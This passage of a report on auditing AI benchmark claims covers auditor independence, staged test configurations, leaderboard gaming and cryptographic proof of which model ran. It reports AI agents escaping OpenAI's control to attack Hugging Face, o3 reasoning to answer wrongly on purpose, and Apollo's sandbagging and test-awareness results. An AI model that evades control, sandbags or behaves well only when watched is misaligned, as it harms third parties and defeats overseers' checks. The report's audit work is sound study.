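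Suppose the developer in the invented example pays an outside firm to re-score its 400 answers from logs the developer controls. The firm gets 2 for control but 1 for evidence, so the audit's overall grade cannot exceed 1, however well the firm scores the answers. Better records would raise that limit, but hiring a more prestigious firm would not. Even an authentic log covers only what was put into it, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to come with a statement of whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

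Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades because audits with the same overall grade can differ widely in how they handle their weakest class of faults. In the paper's model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch and report anywhere from 0% to 51.6% of faults in that class.

### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but think this is not enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Auditors who specialise in frontier models may find it hard to stay below these thresholds, because so few companies build such models. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors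 from holding shares directly in the company they audit.

Even an auditor who takes no money from a developer can depend on it for access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, model access or funding behind it had at most partial independence by the paper's criteria. The researchers count free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. An auditor who hopes to test a developer's next model similarly depends on the developer to grant access.

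Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies pick their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they propose standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

Good access can be of little use to an auditor if the developer has the right to edit the report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about it. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account. Reuters has also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this restricts an auditor depends on what counts as confidential. If a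 developer could classify its number of attempts as a trade secret, the auditor might learn that the 70% was the best of three runs and be unable to publish that.

Staff who move between auditors and developers also create conflicts of interest, since they may go easy on a former or future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. Because the pool of experts is small, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole auditing firms, it would make each firm more dependent on a single client, which the rules on fees are meant to prevent.

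### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on the same day in August. The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Auditors of evaluation scores have to negotiate the same terms on access, independence and publication as these investigators of an incident.

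Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI at first allowed two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goyal and colleagues write that the two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

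The investigators worked from internal records that no customer could see, but they could not question the model to test an explanation. They had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Readers applying Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol would also want to know whether those agents came from the same model family as the ones under investigation.

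OpenAI's influence on the published text is harder to assess. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI altered the report's structure, tone and emphasis, while the researchers maintained that the main conclusions were unchanged. The statement from Wijk and colleagues is valuable because they saw the missing material. However, changes of emphasis can affect what readers conclude even when no facts are removed. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping control of the wording and letting the developer object only to specific confidential details.

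One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader called for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and for legislation to require that access if companies would not agree. The restrictive terms would also be a poor model for auditing a score, because an auditor limited to questions agreed in advance could find a second run in the logs and have no right to ask about it.

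### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though the details of access and reporting were not yet settled.

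According to Reuters, the companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

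During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, Maxwell Zeff and Berber Jin reported that the company dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him verbally, without details or anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual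 property. He called the firings "pretextual" in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says that an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. The company also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It declined to discuss details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, auditors rely on employees to explain what a log means or why 20 tasks are missing, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. An audit agreement could help by naming the people who may answer questions and the subjects they may discuss.

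In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones found the terms restrictive and uneven. Apollo is to work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's scope is narrower than it proposed in October, when it said evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's criticism rests largely on terms published by OpenAI and the assessors.

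Goodfire is to use its tools to monitor OpenAI's training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and improve the models. This could well make the models safer, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assurance separate from consulting, and Goodfire would be badly placed to judge its own fixes.

### What laws and accords require

Existing audit rules mostly address other problems. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the law defines an independent auditor only by who controls the auditor, and does not address shared models or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The EU AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, some by the company itself and others by an outside body. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

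According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk and is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack. They also mention the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that proposes audits of frontier AI companies. The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in September provides for independent reviews, but RBC-Ukraine reports that it gives no clear instructions on how to conduct them.

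None of these measures specifically requires a developer to have a published benchmark score checked. A large customer may have more leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. A company considering the invented model could similarly make the contract conditional on an auditor having access to the logs of all 400 tasks and the right to publish the corrected score.

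## Checking the configuration under which the model was tested

With the developer's settings and logs, an auditor can compare the tested system with the one customers get. Developers often set up a special configuration for the test, and part of the reported score may depend on the differences.

### Why developers stage evaluations

Developers and outside evaluators often use a staged configuration to estimate the most a model can do. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a network needs a test with skilled prompting, a large budget and no refusals, because a determined attacker would not stop at the default settings. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in roughly this way. Without its production safeguards, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. According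 to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the released version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. A customer who repeated ExploitBench on that version would therefore presumably get a much lower score, though each score would be correct for the configuration tested.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately choose a setup that understates what a model can do. In one series of cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caps each task at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness. AISI acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities, but without the cap, recent models succeed so often that it could not estimate how long a task they can handle. The fixed setup also keeps the models comparable.

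Choosing a configuration for a test becomes a fault when someone reports the result as if it described another configuration. A buyer will be disappointed if they expect the model's best possible performance in everyday use, and a regulator will underestimate the danger if they assume that a model tested under restrictions can do no better without them.

### From the settings file to a list of differences

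The auditor starts with the settings file, which the harness reads at the start of a run. This file should supply the technical fields of the rewritten claim, such as the reasoning setting and the budget, but it may not contain everything the model received. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the harness and the company that serves the model, and that the full set can be hard to reconstruct. The auditor should therefore compare the file with the logs of several tasks, checking the opening instructions, the available tools and where the run stopped.

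Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows how detailed a record of the test configuration can be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, describes its prompt, its three editing and command tools, and its limits of 2 million new tokens and 20 million re-read from a cache. It also explains why it runs 484 of the 500 tasks, and it keeps a dated log of every change.

Next, the auditor compares each setting with the released product and lists every difference. This requires knowing which product the claim is about, because a developer may sell one model in several forms. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, is slightly different in ordinary ChatGPT conversations than in the API and in Codex, its coding tool. It also warns that its benchmark runs may use different prompts and tools from ChatGPT.

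Even small differences belong on the list. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a message, similar to one in Codex, that asks for "clean, mergeable code" and discourages needless test files. A customer who connects to the model directly would have to write that message. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across all reasoning settings. The best setting may vary from test to test, so a customer who chooses one setting might not match all the published scores.

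The developer may also have tested the rival or older model in a comparison under an unrepresentative configuration. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five results in the Astra announcement after publishing it. One change raised Sol's score on a test of recent vulnerabilities from 5.5% to 11.5% by using a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was looking into reversing that change.

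An auditor can dismiss some differences without running any tests. Epoch AI's 16 missing tasks make up 3.2% of the benchmark, so they could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, because models in another evaluation had solved 11 of the 16. If the largest possible effect falls within the margin the auditor set beforehand, the difference needs no further work.

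For the remaining differences, the auditor re-runs the evaluation, changing one factor at a time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It then re-evaluated the main models and left the older results out of its default graph, which kept its comparisons fair. But nobody can tell from the combined upgrade how much of the rise came from the token limits alone. An auditor would need to know that if customers had the new harness but the old limits.

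### A staged series

Testers can also plan a series of changes in advance. The model version, tasks and grader stay the same throughout the series in this table.

| Configuration | What changes | What the change in score isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The model sees the task and writes an answer | The starting point, with no help from other software |
| Tools added | The model can run commands and edit files | The value of acting and seeing the results |
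| Full harness | The software adds memory, retries and management of long sessions | The contribution of the surrounding software |
| Larger budget | The model gets more tokens and time | Failures caused by running out of budget |
| Safeguards on | The filters and monitors of the product are active | The ability that the safeguards withhold from users |

Each step can affect the score considerably. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. A developer that published only the fourth row would report an upper limit on the model's performance, while one that published only the first might badly understate it.

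None of the five rows describes the product that most customers use, which has its safeguards on and an ordinary budget, so the auditor has to test that configuration separately. Subtracting the effect of the safeguards from the third row would give the right answer only if the safeguards lower the model's score by as much on a small budget as on a large one.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

Results from ARC-AGI-3 show how strongly two factors can interact. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing, and its score compares the model's actions with those of human players. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results on the day OpenAI launched the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter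 harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarizes the earlier part of a long session.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
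| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37.2 points apart, but they come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points.

If an auditor changed one factor at a time, the gain attributed to each factor would depend on the order of the changes. The score rises by 63.4 points from the Standard harness with no reasoning effort to the Provider Adapter with maximum effort. An auditor who changed the harness first would attribute 61.5 points to the harness and 1.9 to reasoning. An auditor who raised the effort first would attribute 27.5 points to reasoning and 35.9 to the harness.

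With two factors, the auditor can avoid this problem by running all four combinations. Five factors that are each on or off have 32 combinations, and testing them all would cost more than half a million dollars at the $17,000 to $50,000 that each ARC-AGI-3 run cost. A cheaper plan needs 12 runs. The auditor tests the released and staged configurations, then changes one factor at a time from the released configuration and reverses one factor at a time from the staged one. The report can give a single figure for a factor if its two estimates agree, but should give both if they differ as much as they do here.

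OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness has such a large effect on scores. In ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports that each setting helped, but the tripling is their joint effect. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction to keep the relevant details of a long session.

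OpenAI argues that comparisons should use the settings it recommends, since its own products use them. ARC Prize counts deciding what to remember as part of the test, and expects a future artificial general intelligence to do this through a minimal interface. OpenAI's argument is stronger for a buyer of Codex, who gets both settings. For comparing companies' models, a shared harness is easier to defend, especially because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which serves both Codex buyers and readers comparing companies' models.

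The Astra announcement was less careful. Its results table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was tested in the Standard harness and Astra, as a footnote disclosed, in OpenAI's own. Many news outlets repeated the comparison without the footnote, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. An auditor could confirm the 99.9% but not the 92-point lead over Sol, because OpenAI had shown weeks earlier that the harness alone could triple Sol's score.

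### Budgets, attempts and safeguards

A larger token budget can change a score as much as a better harness can. OpenAI reports that on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Because that figure is the largest gain, an auditor could not use it to correct other models' scores. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

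AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this to other kinds of work. Raising the total budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Harder tasks generally need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the hardest ones first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

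Newer models also gained more from extra tokens. AISI measured how long a cybersecurity task could be, in human working time, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. For the best current models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. Comparing models on a small budget can therefore hide much of the lead a new model would have on a large budget.

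Extra tokens do not always improve a score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for instance by running code. An auditor of a coding score should therefore expect the budget to affect the result, and could test two or three budgets to see whether the score has levelled off.

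Testers can also use their budget for more attempts at each task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks with one attempt per task, and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. The margins of error are wide, at 15.9 and 12.9 points respectively, but comparing the second score with another model's single-attempt score would give GPT-5.5 a large advantage.

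Safeguards can also affect how models compare. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks that it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review, a feature that checks an agent's actions. Sol's failure rate was 22.0% without Auto-review and 4.3% with it, while Astra's was 2.4% and 1.8%. Astra failed less often in both tests, but the gap shrank from 19.6 percentage points to 2.5. The results without Auto-review are more informative about the models themselves, while those with it are more informative about what users of the protected products can expect.

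Sometimes an outside tester doesn't get to test the final safeguards. After AISI's experts broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them and gave AISI a version to test again. But OpenAI says a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked. A reader told only that AISI had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards might assume it had checked the released version.

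### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard that scores models from users' votes. Users submit a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, LMArena promised to change its rules after Meta entered a different version of a model from the one it released.

The model was Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch text, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Meta advertised an "experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on LMArena, putting it in second place. Users then noticed that Maverick did much worse on other platforms. LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons between models. The entry had given long, heavily formatted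 answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models often had very close scores, so a fall of 30 places may overstate the difference in quality. Meta had also disclosed that its entry was experimental, as Willison records. But "experimental" suggests an early version of the same model, and readers could not have guessed from that word that Meta had tuned its entry for the kind of vote LMArena counts.

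In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the problem went beyond one entry. They counted 27 private Meta models on the leaderboard in the month before Llama 4's release, and noted that the listed version of a model was not guaranteed to match the public one. When a company tests many variants and publishes the best score, that score is partly due to luck. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but their main proposal, to publish every score permanently, would bind Cohere too.

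LMArena did not adopt that remedy, so companies may still test several unreleased variants. But it made two changes that help with checking which configuration was tested. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a score based on votes cast before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wanted a score listed before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.

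The fresh votes protect better than a written confirmation because they measure the public model directly. A confirmation gives Arena grounds for removing an entry, but it is still the company's own claim, and checking it requires separate tests of model identity. Even an identical model can behave differently with different standing instructions. The April 2026 policy still let companies choose those instructions for public models, but a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions this option.

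### When a model recognises a test

A test can match the released product in every setting and still differ from real use because the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most for claims about honesty or restraint, because a model might behave well only when it detects signs that it is being watched.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Some models have shown signs of it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 similar reasons to do badly, such as a warning that high scores could lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in one of these tests and 100% in two others.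 It was the first OpenAI model Apollo tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. In the test with 99.6% accuracy, 52% of the samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matched its developers' intentions. Some of the reasoning mentioned a sandbagging test. In the counterfactual samples, which gave the model no reason to underperform, the figure was 0%.

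This contrast is good evidence that giving the model a reason to underperform made the situation look like a test, but it does not show that awareness of the test caused the good behaviour. If awareness had caused it, the model should have sandbagged more often in the other 48% of samples. Even if every wrong answer came from those samples, their error rate would be below 1% (0.4 divided by 48). But the model may have recognised the test without writing anything about it, and Apollo's method cannot detect that. The result is therefore reassuring about the model's behaviour in this test, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in a situation it takes to be real.

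Across all of Apollo's samples, the figure for GPT-5.5 was 22.1%, so the 52% also does not apply to the model in general. The overall figure was up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. If the trend continues, good behaviour in tests will become harder to interpret.

Awareness of being tested is probably a smaller concern for an ordinary coding score, because it is less likely to change the model's behaviour. But re-running the test in another configuration would not reveal such a change, because the model could recognise the same tasks in both. An auditor can report how often references to a test appear in the logs, and compare that with logs of real work if the developer provides them.

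### Re-running the invented tasks

In the invented example, the developer's model solved 280 of 400 software tasks. Suppose the settings file shows that the developer used high reasoning and 2 million tokens per task, while customers get medium reasoning and 200,000 tokens by default. The harness and safeguards are the same as in the product. The developer also switched off internet access, and the auditor does too, because the correct fixes are public and the model might look them up.

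The auditor runs the same 400 tasks with the customers' settings, and the model solves 232. All the figures below are invented as well.

| | Released configuration solves it | Released configuration fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged configuration solves it | 212 | 68 |
| Staged configuration fails | 20 | 100 |

The staged configuration solves 70% and the released one 58%, a difference of 12 percentage points. To find the margin of error, the auditor gives each task a value: 1 if only the staged configuration solved it, −1 if only the released one did, and 0 if the results agree. The average is (68 − 20) / 400, or 0.12. The variance of the values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

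88/400 − 0.12² = 0.2056

Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0227. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the paired difference is 12 points, plus or minus 4.4. For other tasks of this kind, the true difference is probably between about 8 and 16 points.

Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat the runs as if they had used unrelated sets of tasks, and so would add the variances, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.2100 and 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. Dividing the sum by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0337, which makes the margin 6.6 points.

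The paired comparison is more precise because it removes differences in task difficulty. The two configurations mostly fail the same tasks. If each were tested on a separate set of tasks, one might happen to get an easier set, and the auditor would need about 880 tasks per configuration to reach a margin of 4.4 points.

Pairing does not guarantee this improvement. With the same totals of 280 and 232, the paired margin could range from 3.2 points, if the staged configuration solved every task the released one did, to 8.2 points, if the two solved as few of the same tasks as possible. The auditor therefore needs the results for each task, which a developer can usually supply without revealing the tasks.

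Chance is a likely reason that the released configuration solved 20 tasks the staged one did not, despite having fewer tokens and less reasoning. The auditor can check this by repeating the staged run. Suppose the repeat solves 276 tasks, with 22 solved only the first time and 18 only the second. The difference is one point, plus or minus 3.1, which gives the auditor no reason to doubt the reported 280. The repeat also shows that the results of about 40 tasks can change between runs with the same settings. Chance could therefore account for many of the 88 disagreements between the two configurations, but it is very unlikely to account for their 68 to 20 split. If the configurations were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million comparisons.

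To separate the two causes, the auditor runs the two remaining combinations. The model solves 240 tasks with high reasoning and the customers' budget, and 262 with medium reasoning and the large budget. Compared with the released configuration, high reasoning alone adds 8 tasks, the large budget alone adds 30, and both together add 48. The budget probably matters more, and customers who can pay for more tokens would recover much of the difference. The combined gain is 10 tasks more than the sum of the separate gains, which might mean that high reasoning helps more with a larger budget, but single runs are too noisy to establish that.

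The auditor confirms the rewritten claim, which specifies the 2-million-token budget and the high reasoning setting. The claim on the developer's website, "Our model solves 70% of real-world software tasks", does not hold for the default product even on these 400 tasks. The default product, which is what buyers would get, solves 232 of them, and the buyers in the example would look elsewhere if it solved fewer than 260.

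## Proving which model was run and that no runs were left out

In the invented example, the auditor relied on a settings file and logs that the developer had supplied. A dishonest developer could have produced the logs with a stronger model, changed some failures to passes, or handed over only the best of several runs. An auditor has to rule out each separately, because an unedited log can still come from the wrong model or be the best of several runs. Cryptography and special hardware can help establish which model ran and that nobody altered the record, but neither shows on its own that there were no other runs.

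### Hash commitments and signed logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or find two files with the same hash.

A developer can therefore commit to a file without showing it to anyone. Before the invented test, the developer would hash the model's weights, the 400 tasks, the harness, the grader and the settings, and send the hashes to the auditor. After the test, it would hand over the files, and the auditor would hash them again. If the hashes match, the files have not changed since the developer committed to them. The developer should add random characters to anything short before hashing it, because otherwise someone could hash every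 likely value and see which one matches.

A developer could commit to the hash of one model and run another, so a matching hash does not prove that the developer used the hashed files. To check the hash of the weights, the auditor also needs the weights, which few developers will hand over.

A developer can sign a log with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. However, the developer can still edit its own log and sign it again. To reveal such edits, it can send evidence to an outside witness during the run. The logging software hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and the witness keeps a copy of this final hash. If the developer later changes a failure to a pass, the log's final hash no longer matches the witness's copy. Ghanem and Al-Bander give witnessed logs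 2 out of 3 for evidence independence, one more than ordinary provider logs. They reserve the top grade for methods that also prevent a developer from inventing a record before hashing it.

Even a witnessed record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the recording tool. A hash of such a reading would be valid even if the end of the page were missing, as it might be. The log of a long agent run could be cut short in the same way.

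### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run benchmarks for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys.
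2. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result, together with the enclave's public key, using a secret key that nobody can extract. This signed statement is an attestation. The developer and the auditor check it against the published image and the chip maker's public key.
3. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and grading code, so that only the enclave can open them.
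4. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single score.
5. The chip signs a second statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. This statement goes into a public log.

The result shows which weights produced the score, although the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. A customer can later get a similar attestation that a reply came from the same weights.

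Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% outside the enclave, though that setup also differed in how much text the model could take in. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed version of another, and the paper treats an audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation. The 7.5-point gap suggests that an auditor should attach the score only to the version tested.

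These benchmarks consisted of questions and answers. If a coding agent used tools outside the enclave, the attestation would not show that the tools' replies were genuine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lists three requirements: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

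South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to benchmarks:

1. The developer converts the model's calculation into a long list of equations that hold only if every step is correct.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and saves the answers.
3. For each answer, it generates a proof that weights with a particular hash produce this answer to this question.
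4. Anyone can then check the proofs, confirm that the hash is the same in all of them, and calculate the score. A further proof can hide the answers and reveal only the score.

This proves that a model with those weights gives those answers, without relying on a special chip. Showing that customers get the same model would require new proofs for the replies they receive. Hiding the answers is much harder in a coding test, because the developer would also have to prove that it ran the code correctly.

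South and colleagues suggest saving effort by proving only the outputs that someone challenges. Suppose a developer commits to 400 answers and the auditor then challenges 50 at random. If the developer faked 20 of the 400, the auditor has about a 94% chance of challenging at least one fake.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Extra cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Very little computing | No practical limit |
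| Signed, witnessed log | Very little computing, plus the cost of a witness | No practical limit |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
| Enclave on a graphics chip (Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*) | Speed falls by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one | 8 billion parameters |
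| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | 46 minutes per token for a small language model | 250,000 parameters for the language model; about 1.1 million for part of an image model |

The $5.80 is about 48 times the price on a graphics chip, but the enclave accounts for only a factor of 2.2. The rest comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor, so the graphics-chip result is a better guide to what a developer would pay. Google DeepMind's double-blind tests of a Gemini model in a secure computing environment suggest that 8 billion parameters is probably no longer the limit on model size.

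Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use. If each of the 400 invented tasks took only 10,000 tokens, proving every token would take about 350 years of computing time, even for the small language model. The developer could split the work across many machines, but South and colleagues concede that the method is too slow for frontier models. These figures date from 2024, and newer systems may be faster.

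### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Commitments, attestations and proofs all require the developer's cooperation. An auditor who can only use a public interface can instead collect replies from two sources and test whether the same model could have produced both sets.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared commercial interfaces with copies of the models that they controlled. They measured the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token or character. They then calculated a distance between sources A and B:

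distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If A and B serve the same model, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source, so the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large the distance might get by chance, an auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate it each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

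With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models altered by compression or watermarking (adding a hidden signal to the text), so it typically caught about three-quarters of them. It caught every swap between different models except some between close relatives in the Llama family, where power was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11.

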